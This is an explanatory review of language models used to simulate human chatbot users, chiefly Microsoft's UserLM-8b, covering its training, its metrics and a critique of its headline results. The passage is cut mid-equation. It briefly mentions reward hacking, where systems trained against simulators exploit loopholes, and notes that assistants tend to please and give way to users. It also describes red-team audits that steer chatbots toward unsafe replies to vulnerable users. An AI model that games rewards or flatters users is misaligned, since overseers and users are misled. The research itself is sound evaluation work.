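# Language models fine-tuned to simulate human users, and how they compare with prompted general models

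## What a user simulator is and how one is trained

A user simulator is a language model that writes the human user's turns in a conversation with an AI assistant. The assistant answers as it would answer a person, and the two take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or it reaches a turn limit. Researchers use simulators to get thousands of conversations without recruiting a person for each one.

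Developers usually make a user simulator by instructing a general assistant model to act as a user, which is called a prompted simulator. They can also make a specialised simulator by tuning a model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on what people actually wrote, answered or chose. The best-known example is UserLM-8b, a small model trained on the user's side of chatbot conversations. Prompting takes little work and needs no training data, so whether specialised training is worthwhile depends on what prompted simulators get wrong and whether those errors matter for the task.

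### Why researchers want simulated users

Most tests of language models pose one complete question and grade the answer, but people mostly don't use assistants that way. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, point out that users rarely state everything they want at the start, often write very little because typing takes effort, and sometimes phrase requests confusingly. A fixed list of questions cannot reproduce these conversations, because a person's later messages depend on the assistant's earlier replies.

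Training an assistant requires more conversations than testing one. An assistant that learns by trial and error needs a partner to practice with, and Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, judged that learning from scratch with real users was impractical for this reason. User simulators can also be used without an assistant, to predict how people would answer a survey or react to a message. Naous and colleagues suggest that a model of users could write free-text answers to survey questions, where earlier models only estimated the distribution of answers.

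Safety testing is perhaps the clearest case for simulation, because sending people in a psychotic episode to an untested chatbot could harm them. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play 30 vulnerable users. Each user combined one of five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with one of six things such a user might seek from a chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations, and another model scored the chatbots' replies for risk. The team ran the tests on Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic has used in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

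Risk scores were highest with simulated psychosis and mania, and they rose as conversations went on, which a single-question test would have missed. Clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average. But the prompt also told the simulator to steer towards a safety failure, so the risk scores show possible failures but don't measure how often they happen with real patients. *SimAI* (2026), which also tests assistants on simulated vulnerable users, leaves it to future work to check such findings against expert role-play and real interactions.

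### From rules to prompts

User simulation predates current chatbots. It was first used for task-oriented dialogue systems, which are programs that do tasks such as booking a table or finding a hotel. In the 1990s, researchers simulated the user with a table of probabilities for the next user action given the system's last action. This simulated user had no goal, so it could ask for a cheap hotel and a moment later for an expensive one. In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues fixed this in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* by giving the simulated user a goal and an agenda. The goal holds constraints (a bar, in the centre, serving beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of pending actions, and the program takes the next one or few from the top. It starts with one "inform" action per constraint and one "request"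 action per item wanted, with a goodbye at the bottom. If the system mishears and offers a wine bar while asking about price, the program adds both a correction and an answer about price to the stack. The correction is on top, so the simulated user gives it first and answers about price on the next turn.

Schatzmann and colleagues set all the simulator's probabilities by hand, with no dialogue data, and trained a dialogue system on simulated conversations. Its performance levelled off after roughly 25,000 conversations. When 40 people held 160 spoken dialogues with the trained system, 145 (90.6%) ended with a correct venue. This shows that a system trained against a crude simulator can work with humans. The paper reports no rival system tested on the same people, so the result doesn't show how much a better simulator would have helped.

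Hand-written rules need an expert for every new domain, and over the next decade researchers gradually replaced them with learned parts. Keizer, Gasic and colleagues, in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, kept the agenda but estimated its random decisions from real user data. Li and colleagues built a simulator for booking cinema tickets in which an agenda chooses the action and a neural network phrases it. Other simulators dropped the agenda. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) lists neural simulators that learn to produce the user's next action, or the user's words, from recorded dialogues. The simulator in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) started from a network already pretrained on general text, which received the conversation and a running list of unfinished goals. These learned simulators needed labelled data, often a lot of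 it.

Large language models let developers build a user simulator without rules or training data. A developer can describe the goal, paste in the conversation so far and ask for the user's next message. According to Naous and colleagues, most recent work prompts an assistant model this way. The results are fluent but unreliable. *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sekulić, Terragni and colleagues, 2024) lists faults that include invented details, repetition and unfinished goals. To address them, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2, an open model from Meta, on 2,500 dialogues from a telephone system for car-service appointments. The fine-tuned model had a success rate of 40% in new simulated calls, compared with 15% for Llama-2 without fine-tuning, prompted with two example dialogues, and 27% for Flan-T5, the best prompted model in the comparison.

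### Three kinds of model, and the chats they learn from

A pretrained model (or base model) has learned only to continue text. Developers usually turn one into a chatbot, or assistant model, by fine-tuning it on examples of instructions and good responses, then optionally training it further on human preferences (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024, *WildChat*). A specialised simulator is trained to produce the user's requests instead of the answers. This training requires records of what people type to chatbots, and most of the records used in research on general chat simulators come from three public collections.

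| Collection | Conversations | People | Chatbots | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | Visitors from 204,736 IP addresses | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | Visitors from 210,479 IP addresses | 25 models, mostly Vicuna | April to August 2023 |
| PRISM | 8,011 | 1,500 paid participants | 21 models | November to December 2023 |

Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from a free website where visitors could chat with models or compare them side by side. Both datasets are large and reasonably natural, but each reflects the particular group of people who used the service. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 62% of opening messages asked for help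 with writing or something similar, and at least one of two automatic filters flagged about a tenth of all user turns as toxic. Not every "user" was a person typing. Naous and colleagues found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations, and Zheng and colleagues suspected that scripts had submitted some of the conversations in their dataset. A newer WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found such large spikes in its later traffic that it analysed only conversations from before September 2024.

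PRISM is small and controlled. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited English speakers born in 75 countries and had each fill in a survey about their background and values before chatting. Participants held some conversations on anything they liked, some on their values and some on a controversial subject. Researchers can use the survey to connect what people typed with their background and values, which they can't do with the anonymous logs. However, the team paid participants £9 an hour and told them to keep each conversation going for at least two turns, and it instructed the chatbots to answer in 50 words or fewer.

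### Flipping the dialogue

Developers train an ordinary assistant on a chat log by having it predict the assistant's replies. To train a user simulator, they have a model predict the human's messages in the same log, which Naous and colleagues call "flipping the dialogue." This is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to predict example texts.

Conversation logs don't include a description of the user's goal, so the first step is to add a task intent, a short description of what the simulated user wants. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o read each whole conversation and summarise the user's aim without the details. Without an intent, the simulator can't be directed towards a task, but if the intent is complete, the simulator tends to repeat it. Because the summary is based on the whole conversation, it may include wishes that the real person formed only halfway through.

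The next step is to cut the conversation before each user message. Write $g$ for the intent, $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the assistant's reply. The model learns

$$P(u_t \mid g, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

the probability of the user's next message given the intent and the conversation so far. It builds this up one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The training loss is the sum of $-\log P$ over the tokens of the message to be predicted. The assistant's replies are part of the input but add nothing to the loss, so the model gets no practice at writing them.

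Suppose someone types "my basil is going yellow, why" to a chatbot. The assistant suggests too much water or too little light, and asks how often the plant gets watered. The person writes "every day. so stop?", the assistant advises waiting until the soil feels dry, and the person leaves. The intent might read "find out why a houseplant looks unhealthy". These two turns give three training samples:

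| Input | Output to predict |
|---|---|
| The intent | "my basil is going yellow, why" |
| The intent, the first message and the first reply | "every day. so stop?" |
| The intent, both messages and both replies | The end-of-conversation token |

In general, $K$ turns give $K+1$ samples. The extra sample teaches the simulator when to leave, because people usually leave a chatbot without saying so. Without a way to leave, the simulator would never end a conversation. The sample's target is the end-of-conversation token, a special symbol that developers add to the model's vocabulary to represent the user's departure. The same token covers satisfied users and those who gave up in frustration, because the two look the same in the log.

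The same method can be used to train other simulators. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of it that includes a persona, a description of the person to be simulated, among the inputs. Every simulator trained this way has the same weakness. It is trained only on real conversation histories, but in use it has written half of the history itself, and an early mistake stays in the input for every later turn.

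### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text that people really wrote. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. Lower is better. For a user simulator, the sum runs only over the tokens of user messages.

If a model gives the four tokens in a message probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0025, about 4.5. Loosely, this is the uncertainty of choosing among four or five equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10. Typos can greatly raise the perplexity of a model that gives high probability only to tidy prose. If the person had mistyped the third word and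 the first model gave that token a probability of only 0.001, its perplexity would rise from 4.5 to about 14.

Perplexity takes little compute and needs no judge, but it tests one message at a time, each following a real conversation history. It can't show whether a simulator will stay coherent over ten turns that it writes itself. It also requires the probabilities a model assigns to text it didn't write, which companies selling access to closed models mostly don't provide.

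### Reinforcement learning and LLM judges

Reinforcement learning needs only a score, called the reward, instead of the examples of correct output that supervised fine-tuning needs. The model generates a message or a whole conversation, a rule scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Schatzmann and colleagues gave their dialogue system 20 points for a successful conversation and subtracted one per turn, so success in six turns earned 14. Developers can train the assistant this way, with the simulator as its partner, or train the simulator itself, with a reward for sounding human, for example. Either model may learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of the behaviour the score was meant to measure. Li and colleagues warned in 2016 that a system trained against a learned simulator can exploit the simulator's loopholes and achieve "successes"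 that no real user would recognise.

Simple rules can't measure qualities such as realism or empathy, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another model's output. The judge gets the transcript and a description of the scale, and returns a number. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle delusional and distressed users, uses a judge to score every turn and human annotators to check a subset. The reliability of such scores varies. In the mental-health audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two judge models from different companies correlated at 0.91 on the main measure of whole conversations. On single turns, the judge and individual clinicians correlated at 0.49, which was still higher than the 0.41 between pairs of clinicians. Whole-conversation and single-turn scores are not strictly comparable, but I would not take agreement between judges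 as much evidence that they are right.

### Three meanings of "better"

Li and colleagues noted in 2016 that the field had no accepted measure of a good user simulator, and in 2025 Naous and colleagues still found little work on the subject. Measuring quality is hard partly because "better" can mean at least three things.

Researchers can judge a user simulator by how closely it resembles people, using tests such as perplexity and naturalness. Naturalness is how hard the simulator's messages are to tell from those of real users. Researchers can measure it with human raters or with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real messages from simulated ones.

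It can also mean that the simulator carries out its task. Someone testing a booking system needs a simulated user who asks for the right table on the right day. Coverage measures the share of the intent's requirements that the simulator tells the assistant, and task fidelity measures how completely and correctly it carries out the intent as a whole.

It can also mean that the simulator leads to assistants that serve people better. Most users of simulators ultimately want this, but it is the hardest to check because the final test requires real people. Schatzmann and colleagues checked it with their 40 participants. An easier, related test is whether the failures a simulator exposes are the ones that people run into. *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025) reports a strong correlation between simulated and real failure rates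 for its fine-tuned simulator.

A simulator can be useful for training or testing an assistant without closely resembling real users. The agenda-based simulator of 2007 used coded actions and did not behave like a real person, yet the system it trained worked for most of the people who tried it. Sekulić and colleagues found that measures of how closely single messages matched real ones correlated poorly with whether their simulator completed its task. Their fine-tuned model met its goals far more often than the prompted Flan-T5, but used only 112 distinct words against 209, though some of the prompted model's variety came from invented details. Real people also forget to mention requirements, so a faithful simulator will too, and the assistant will then fail at a task that was never fully described to it. That failure should count when estimating how well the assistant will serve the public,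 but it is noise when comparing two assistants on the same task.

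## UserLM-8b, trained on the user's side of chatbot conversations

UserLM-8b is a specialised simulator that writes the user's messages in English conversations with a chatbot. Naous and colleagues developed it at Microsoft Research and released it in October 2025, along with a smaller version, UserLM-1b. The models have about 8 billion and 1 billion weights, respectively. The developers say that UserLM-8b behaves more like a person than a prompted assistant model does, and that tests using it show more realistically how assistants perform. The evidence that it writes like a person is much stronger than the evidence that it makes tests more accurate.

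### The training data

WildChat contains 478,498 English conversations. Naous and colleagues removed repeated prompt templates by finding the most common seven-word sequences in opening messages and checking them by hand, which left 384,336 conversations. They then split the users in each country, assigning 90% to the training set and 5% each to the validation and test sets, and kept all of a user's conversations in the same set. If they had split by conversation instead, the model could have scored well by learning the habits of particular people who also appeared in the test set.

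The 343,951 training conversations yielded about 1.05 million samples. The team updated all the weights of pretrained Llama models, which were better starting points overall than assistant models. Training UserLM-8b took 227 hours on four graphics processors, a small amount of computing for a language model.

### Why the intents leave out details

The researchers wrote three examples by hand to show GPT-4o how general the task intents should be. In one, the user types "List to me 5 beautiful sights in Algeria", and the intent is only that the user wants recommendations of places to see in Algeria. It leaves out the number five and the slightly odd phrasing, so the simulator has to learn to supply such details itself.

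A general intent lets the developer choose the subject while the simulator generates the wording and details. A complete intent would leave the simulator little to do but repeat it. The team also trained comparison models without intents. Providing an intent at test time still improved these models' predictions of real messages, but the models trained with intents benefited most.

However, the model learns to make details up, because in most training samples the real message contains details that the general intent lacks. A one-line intent also contains few details, so the model gets hardly any practice at working through a list of requirements. This probably doesn't matter much for imitating everyday chat, but it could matter a lot when a developer gives the simulator a complete maths problem to pass on.

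### Predicting what other people wrote

The researchers measured perplexity on the held-out WildChat users and on all 8,011 PRISM conversations. PRISM is the harder test because its paid participants chatted with other models in a different setting. The table gives perplexity on PRISM users' messages, where lower is better.

| Model | Without an intent | With a general intent |
|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 14.9 | 7.4 |
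| UserLM-1b | 18.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct (assistant) | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| USP-8b (specialised simulator) | 50.9 | 30.2 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct (assistant) | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama3-8b-Base (pretrained) | 90.0 | 40.9 |

UserLM-8b's perplexity was 64% lower than the best assistant model's, and the gap was largest on the opening message. GPT-4o has no perplexity score, presumably because the calculation needs probabilities that OpenAI doesn't provide.

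Some of this lead is unsurprising, because fine-tuning on user messages directly lowers perplexity on them, and the assistant models had no such training. USP-8b was fine-tuned on user messages, from 94,874 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, and started from the same pretrained Llama model as UserLM-8b. But it was designed to imitate a user with a given profile, and here it received only a general intent, so the comparison may understate its ability.

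### Six tests of behaviour

Naous and colleagues also designed six tests of how a simulator behaves in conversation. To help the prompted simulators, they wrote a prompt explaining that users make typos, put little effort into typing and spread information over several turns, and they chose the wording that gave the lowest perplexity on validation data.

| Test | Better | UserLM-8b | USP-8b | GPT-4o | People |
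|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of opening messages | Higher | 94.6 | 94.4 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| Word overlap with the intent | Lower | 2.7 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending when the real user did (F1) | Higher | 63.5 | 21.3 | 1.4 | – |
| Human-likeness to an AI detector | Higher | 80.2 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | Higher | 94.0 | 98.1 | 38.9 | – |
| Sticking to the original request | Higher | 94.7 | 97.6 | 71.0 | – |

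To measure variety, the team sampled 2,000 opening messages from each simulator and compared them in pairs. Pairs with fewer words in common scored higher. Both specialised simulators scored almost the same as people, while GPT-4o tended to reuse the same words.

People rarely describe their goal in the words of someone else's summary of it. To test whether a simulator copies such a summary, called the intent, the researchers removed common function words and counted how many of the remaining words its messages shared with the intent. They call this test "intent decomposition" and treat a low score as a sign that the simulator reveals its intent gradually and in its own words. But a simulator that wandered off the subject would also score low. UserLM-8b's low score shows that it avoids copying the intent, but not that it conveys the whole intent to the assistant.

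**Ending the conversation.** At each point in the PRISM conversations, the simulator could either continue or produce the end-of-conversation token. Precision is the share of its endings that matched a real ending, and recall is the share of real endings that it caught. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

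GPT-4o had an F1 of 1.4% for ending conversations because it almost never ended them. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 15.3%, with high precision and very low recall. Even a simulator that was right every time it ended a conversation would score only about 2% if it identified just 1% of the real endings.

**Naturalness.** Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, estimated how likely it was that a person had written each of 2,000 opening messages, all 50 to 200 tokens long because the detector is unreliable on very short text. UserLM-8b averaged 80.2 and real users 90.2. None of the prompted models scored above 3.3, even though they were told to use typos and lazy phrasing. Naous and colleagues note that detectors focus on the style of assistants, so a simulator could score well by not sounding like an assistant, even if it didn't sound much like a real user.

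One test checks whether a simulator stays in the user's role. The simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, such as what the monster that Beauty loved was nicknamed. The assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator fails if it picks one of the options. GPT-4o failed in about 61% of 2,000 trials, which suggests that its training as an assistant often overrides an instruction to play a user.

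One test measured whether a simulated user sticks to its request. The user asked a factual question, such as who sang a particular song, and the assistant said it didn't know and proposed a different topic. GPT-4o then judged whether the simulator repeated its question or accepted the new topic. UserLM-8b kept to its question in 94.7% of trials, compared with 71.0% for the GPT-4o simulator.

USP-8b did better than UserLM-8b on the last two tests, but neither test has a human score for comparison. The tests measure how dependable a simulator is. Real people sometimes accept a suggestion or answer their own question, and a simulator that passes every time may be less likely to do so than a real person.

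### Longer conversations

Four of the six tests examine a single message, but a simulator can write a convincing opening and become less convincing over several turns. In *DialogueForge*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this problem in small fine-tuned models a few months before UserLM-8b appeared. They started each conversation with a real opening exchange and a description of the topic, then had one model continue as the user while GPT-4o mini answered. They tested eight models in the user's role and fine-tuned three of the smaller ones: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

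The conversations came from OpenAssistant (413) and Chatbot Arena (1,002). Zhu and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other to see whether the training carried over to new data. They describe the training data both as samples from these collections and as a selection of their own synthetic dialogues, so it is unclear how much of it people wrote.

GPT-4o judged whether each conversation seemed to involve an AI in the human's place. With OpenAssistant openings, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate from 73% to 78% in conversations of up to six turns, and from 27% to 61% in conversations of up to twelve. It helped most in long conversations, but pass rates still fell as conversations grew longer. Zhu and colleagues blame the decline on models losing track of earlier messages and writing increasingly generic replies. Many conversations also reached the turn limit before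 the simulated user had finished its task.

The judge's scores may be a poor measure of realism. Prompted GPT-4o passed more than 90% of the time at six turns, slightly more often than real conversations did, but its messages scored only 3.3 out of 100 on Pangram. Zhu and colleagues got broadly similar results with judges from Anthropic and Google, so the high pass rate probably wasn't just due to GPT-4o favouring its own writing. More likely, LLM judges in general are bad at recognising how people type. The GPT-4o judge mistook far fewer simulated conversations for real ones when it could compare each with a real conversation. In that test, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B beat GPT-4o at six turns, passing as real 45% of the time, but its rate fell to 30% at twelve turns.

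UserLM-8b also looks less human when a detector is given more of the conversation. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tested it again while developing its successor, UserLM-2.0. They combined the user's messages until the text passed 100 words, then ran it through a newer version of Pangram. UserLM-8b scored 40.2, compared with 85.1 for real users. The detector and the conversations had also changed since the original test, so the longer text may not explain the whole drop. Prompted models still scored far lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 8.3.

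Its advantage in ending conversations has also shrunk, and the finding that prompted assistants hardly ever stop no longer holds. In the same study, UserLM-8b ended 37.5% of its conversations within the turn limit, compared with 49.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, an open assistant model about the same size as UserLM-8b. These figures include premature endings, so they don't show that the newer assistants stop at the right moment.

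### Does a larger model make a better simulator?

Naous and colleagues also report that better assistant models make worse user simulators. Llama3-8b-Instruct predicted PRISM users' messages less well than the much smaller Llama3.2-1b-Instruct, with a perplexity of 36.3 against 20.8. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in 38.9% of trials, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4o mini, and was more easily diverted from its question. The researchers suggest that assistants are trained to please whoever they are talking to, whereas a user has to steer the conversation and not give way easily.

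The rest of their results are more mixed. They write that the larger Llama assistant won only one of the six tests and GPT-4o only two, but the published scores show three wins each. Some of these wins are tiny, such as an F1 of 3.51 against 3.47. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. The safest conclusion is that greater size did not reliably help the prompted simulators.

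Increasing model size did help the specialised simulators. UserLM-8b beat UserLM-1b on all six tests and had lower perplexity on both datasets. The largest gain was in ending conversations, where F1 rose from 56.8 to 63.5. Most of the other gains were only a few points. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results make it reasonable to expect a bigger UserLM to do better still.

More recent assistant models weaken the claim further. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users. For each conversation, a language model described how the user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and measured the divergence between the proportions of real and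 simulated users in each cluster, with zero meaning identical proportions.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 0.423 | 0.608 |

Of the 24 simulators, UserLM-8b came closest to real users on writing tasks, but six others came closer on coding. Its scores may be inflated, because it was trained on WildChat and may have seen some of the test conversations. In five of the six families of assistant models, all but Llama, the most capable model was the closest in its family to real users on both kinds of task. Mehri and colleagues found steady improvement with size in only two families, so capability doesn't reliably predict how well a model simulates users. But the scores don't support a general rule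 that better assistants make worse simulators. All the simulators were much further from real users than one group of real users was from another.

### The drop from 74.6% to 57.4%

In the best-known experiment from the UserLM work, Naous and colleagues tested whether a more realistic simulated user would make an assistant's job harder. They used 65 tasks, each either a school-level maths word problem or a short Python programming exercise, with answers that a program can check. Each simulator held ten conversations per task, 650 in all, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant got credit if any solution it proposed during the conversation was correct.

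The GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, 73.2% when GPT-4o mini did, and only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues conclude that realistic users reveal that assistants fail to cope with the indirect and uneven way people express themselves. If so, tests with prompted simulators have overestimated how well assistants serve the public.

The conversations differed in ways that fit this explanation. UserLM-8b's ten conversations on a task typically ranged from about two turns to almost seven, compared with four to just over five for GPT-4o. Its wording also varied more between conversations. In one of the researchers' examples, UserLM-8b described a coding task correctly but in a roundabout way, and the assistant failed where it had succeeded with the more direct GPT-4o simulator.

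But UserLM-8b also changed the tasks. Each task consisted of three to eight pieces of information, and OpenAI's o3 model checked which pieces the simulator passed on. On average, UserLM-8b passed on 76.7% of them and GPT-4o 84.7%. UserLM-8b added at least one demand that was not in the task in 43.8% of its conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Some additions were harmless examples, but in other cases UserLM-8b told the assistant to name the function "rabbit" or to avoid Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. A program that follows such an instruction could fail a test written for the original task.

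An assistant can't reliably solve a problem when it lacks a necessary number, however good it is at understanding people. Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose UserLM-8b left out something essential in a share $q$ of conversations, the assistant failed all of these, and it solved the rest at the same rate as with the GPT-4o simulator. Then

$$(1-q)\times 74.6 = 57.4, \qquad q = 1-\frac{57.4}{74.6} \approx 0.23.$$

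Missing information in 23% of conversations would therefore account for the entire drop, with no effect at all from realistic phrasing. This is only an illustration. Naous and colleagues report the average share of pieces conveyed, and they don't report how many conversations lacked something essential. (UserLM-8b also left out about 23% of the pieces on average, but that is a coincidence, because one figure counts pieces and the other counts conversations.)

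The separate results for maths and coding make the explanation more plausible.

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: information conveyed | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Maths: tasks solved | 85% | 46% |
| Coding: information conveyed | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Coding: tasks solved | 70% | 63% |

The averages imply that about 20 of the 65 tasks were maths problems, yet these produced roughly 70% of the overall drop. Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary, and UserLM-8b left out nearly a quarter. By the same arithmetic as before, 46% of its maths conversations would have to be incomplete for omissions to explain the whole fall from 85% to 46%. That is quite possible, since 47% would be incomplete if those conversations lacked half of their information on average, and about 70% if they lacked a third.

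The coding results better support realism as the explanation. The two simulators conveyed almost the same amount of information, but the assistant solved fewer tasks with UserLM-8b. UserLM-8b also skipped unnecessary details more often, so it may have conveyed the necessary ones at least as well as GPT-4o did. But the difference was only 7 points, and UserLM-8b added demands in 45.5% of its coding conversations.

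### How the output filters shaped the result

Naous and colleagues found that UserLM-8b's unfiltered output wasn't good enough for this experiment, so they added four restrictions. They stopped its messages from starting with "I", "You" or "Here", because it overused these openings. They prevented it from ending the conversation. They also rejected messages that repeated the task or an earlier message word for word, and messages shorter than three words or longer than 25.

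The upper limit on length matters most for interpreting the drop. The researchers introduced it because longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem, and they wanted to study conversations in which users give information gradually. But the limit also excludes an easy kind of conversation that real people have. Gul and colleagues found that real users convey 56% of their goals in the opening message on average, and some people with a maths problem would paste in the whole thing.

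The limit also hides how UserLM-8b writes when its length is not restricted. In the retest by Gul and colleagues, it used a median of 204 words for each goal it conveyed, compared with 34 for real users and 83 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly a third of its messages conveyed no goal, compared with 7% of real users' messages. The filters were therefore part of the reason the simulated user was terse and lazy in the maths and coding experiment.

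### Who causes the failures?

Naous and colleagues did not have people work on the same 65 tasks, so there is no way to know whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to how GPT-4o would perform with the public. People leave things out too, so some omissions are realistic. Testing people would also show whether they leave out as much as UserLM-8b does, and whether they fail to supply the missing detail when the assistant's answer is obviously wrong.

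Gul and colleagues give a partial answer. They split each of 2,000 intents from real conversations into one to seven goals and had each simulator pursue them. UserLM-8b conveyed 64.2% of the goals overall, falling from 88% when there was one goal to 47% when there were seven. GPT-5.6 Luna, a prompted assistant model, fell from 97% to 78%. The real conversations scored 96%, but this is high almost by definition, because the researchers derived the goals from what the users had written. It doesn't show how completely people would convey a task that someone else had given them. UserLM-8b's steep decline is still a problem for anyone who wants to use it on complex tasks.

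Two of UserLM-8b's developers, Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville, co-wrote this later study. It warns that a simulator that omits requirements can make an assistant appear to fail when the simulator is at fault. This is the main objection to treating the drop to 57.4% as a sign that the simulator is realistic.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares UserLM with people on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and traces each failed conversation to the assistant, the user or the test environment. A language model assigned the causes, using categories that the researchers had developed over several rounds of review. Assistants succeeded in 61% of conversations with people and 22% of those with UserLM. People caused 21% of the failures in their conversations, while UserLM caused 75% of the failures in its conversations. When failures caused by the user or the environment are excluded,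 the success rates are 75% with people and 70% with UserLM.

Most of the extra difficulty on those tasks therefore came from the simulator's mistakes. Customer service is a poor fit for a model trained on open-ended chats, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that UserLM-8b sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the service agent. It could cause a much lower share of the failures in maths and coding. The same kind of analysis would be easy to apply to the original 650 conversations. Until someone does that, the 17-point drop is better evidence that UserLM-8b is a difficult user than that GPT-4o would do this badly with real users.

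### Stated limits

In the notes accompanying the model, Microsoft recommends UserLM-8b only for research and advises against commercial use without further testing. The developers tested it only in English. They acknowledge that it sometimes drifts from its role or intent and that it invents requirements. They consider these inventions useful when they make the simulated users more varied, but harmful when they contradict the task. They encourage others to use the four output filters and adapt them to their own tasks. Naous and colleagues add that UserLM-8b may be more likely than an assistant model to produce toxic text, because its underlying pretrained model probably had not had the usual safety training.

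Microsoft suggests making intents as specific as possible so that UserLM-8b invents fewer requirements. This is sensible advice, but the model was trained on general intents. A more specific intent also gives it more to pass on, and it passes on a smaller share of an intent as the number of goals grows. Researchers who use it to compare assistants therefore need to check each conversation for missing and added requirements before they count a failure against the assistant.

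## Does training a model as an assistant make it a worse simulated user?

Unlike a prompted assistant, UserLM-8b never had assistant training and learned from real users' messages. Either difference could explain why it writes more like a person. If the lack of assistant training matters most, a developer could use a pretrained model as the simulated user and skip the fine-tuning. The evidence suggests that assistant training harms simulation, but that switching to a pretrained model only partly fixes the problem.

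*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes the likely mechanism. Models are pretrained on a huge range of writing, but the examples and ratings used afterwards favour helpful, polished and well-structured responses. The model then has to suppress those habits to simulate a user who, for example, types "doesnt work" and leaves the conversation.

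The broadest evidence comes from psychology experiments. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts from 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' responses. They compared pretrained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with versions that had further training. The pretrained version did better in almost every pair. The average difference for instruction-following models was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but among Qwen models it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

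Overconfidence can't fully explain why assistants predict people's responses less well than pretrained models. If assistants only gave the most common response too much probability, their top choice would still match people's responses at least as often as the pretrained model's does. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often. But this result may not apply to simulated chatbot users, because pressing a key in an experiment is very different from writing to a chatbot.

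### Persona mixture models

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, make the argument for conversation. They call a pretrained model a persona mixture model, because it learned from text by a great many people and can continue a conversation as any of them. Write $u$ for the next message, $c$ for the conversation so far, and $z$ for the speaker's unstated mood, beliefs and goals. The distribution of what people write next is then

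$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

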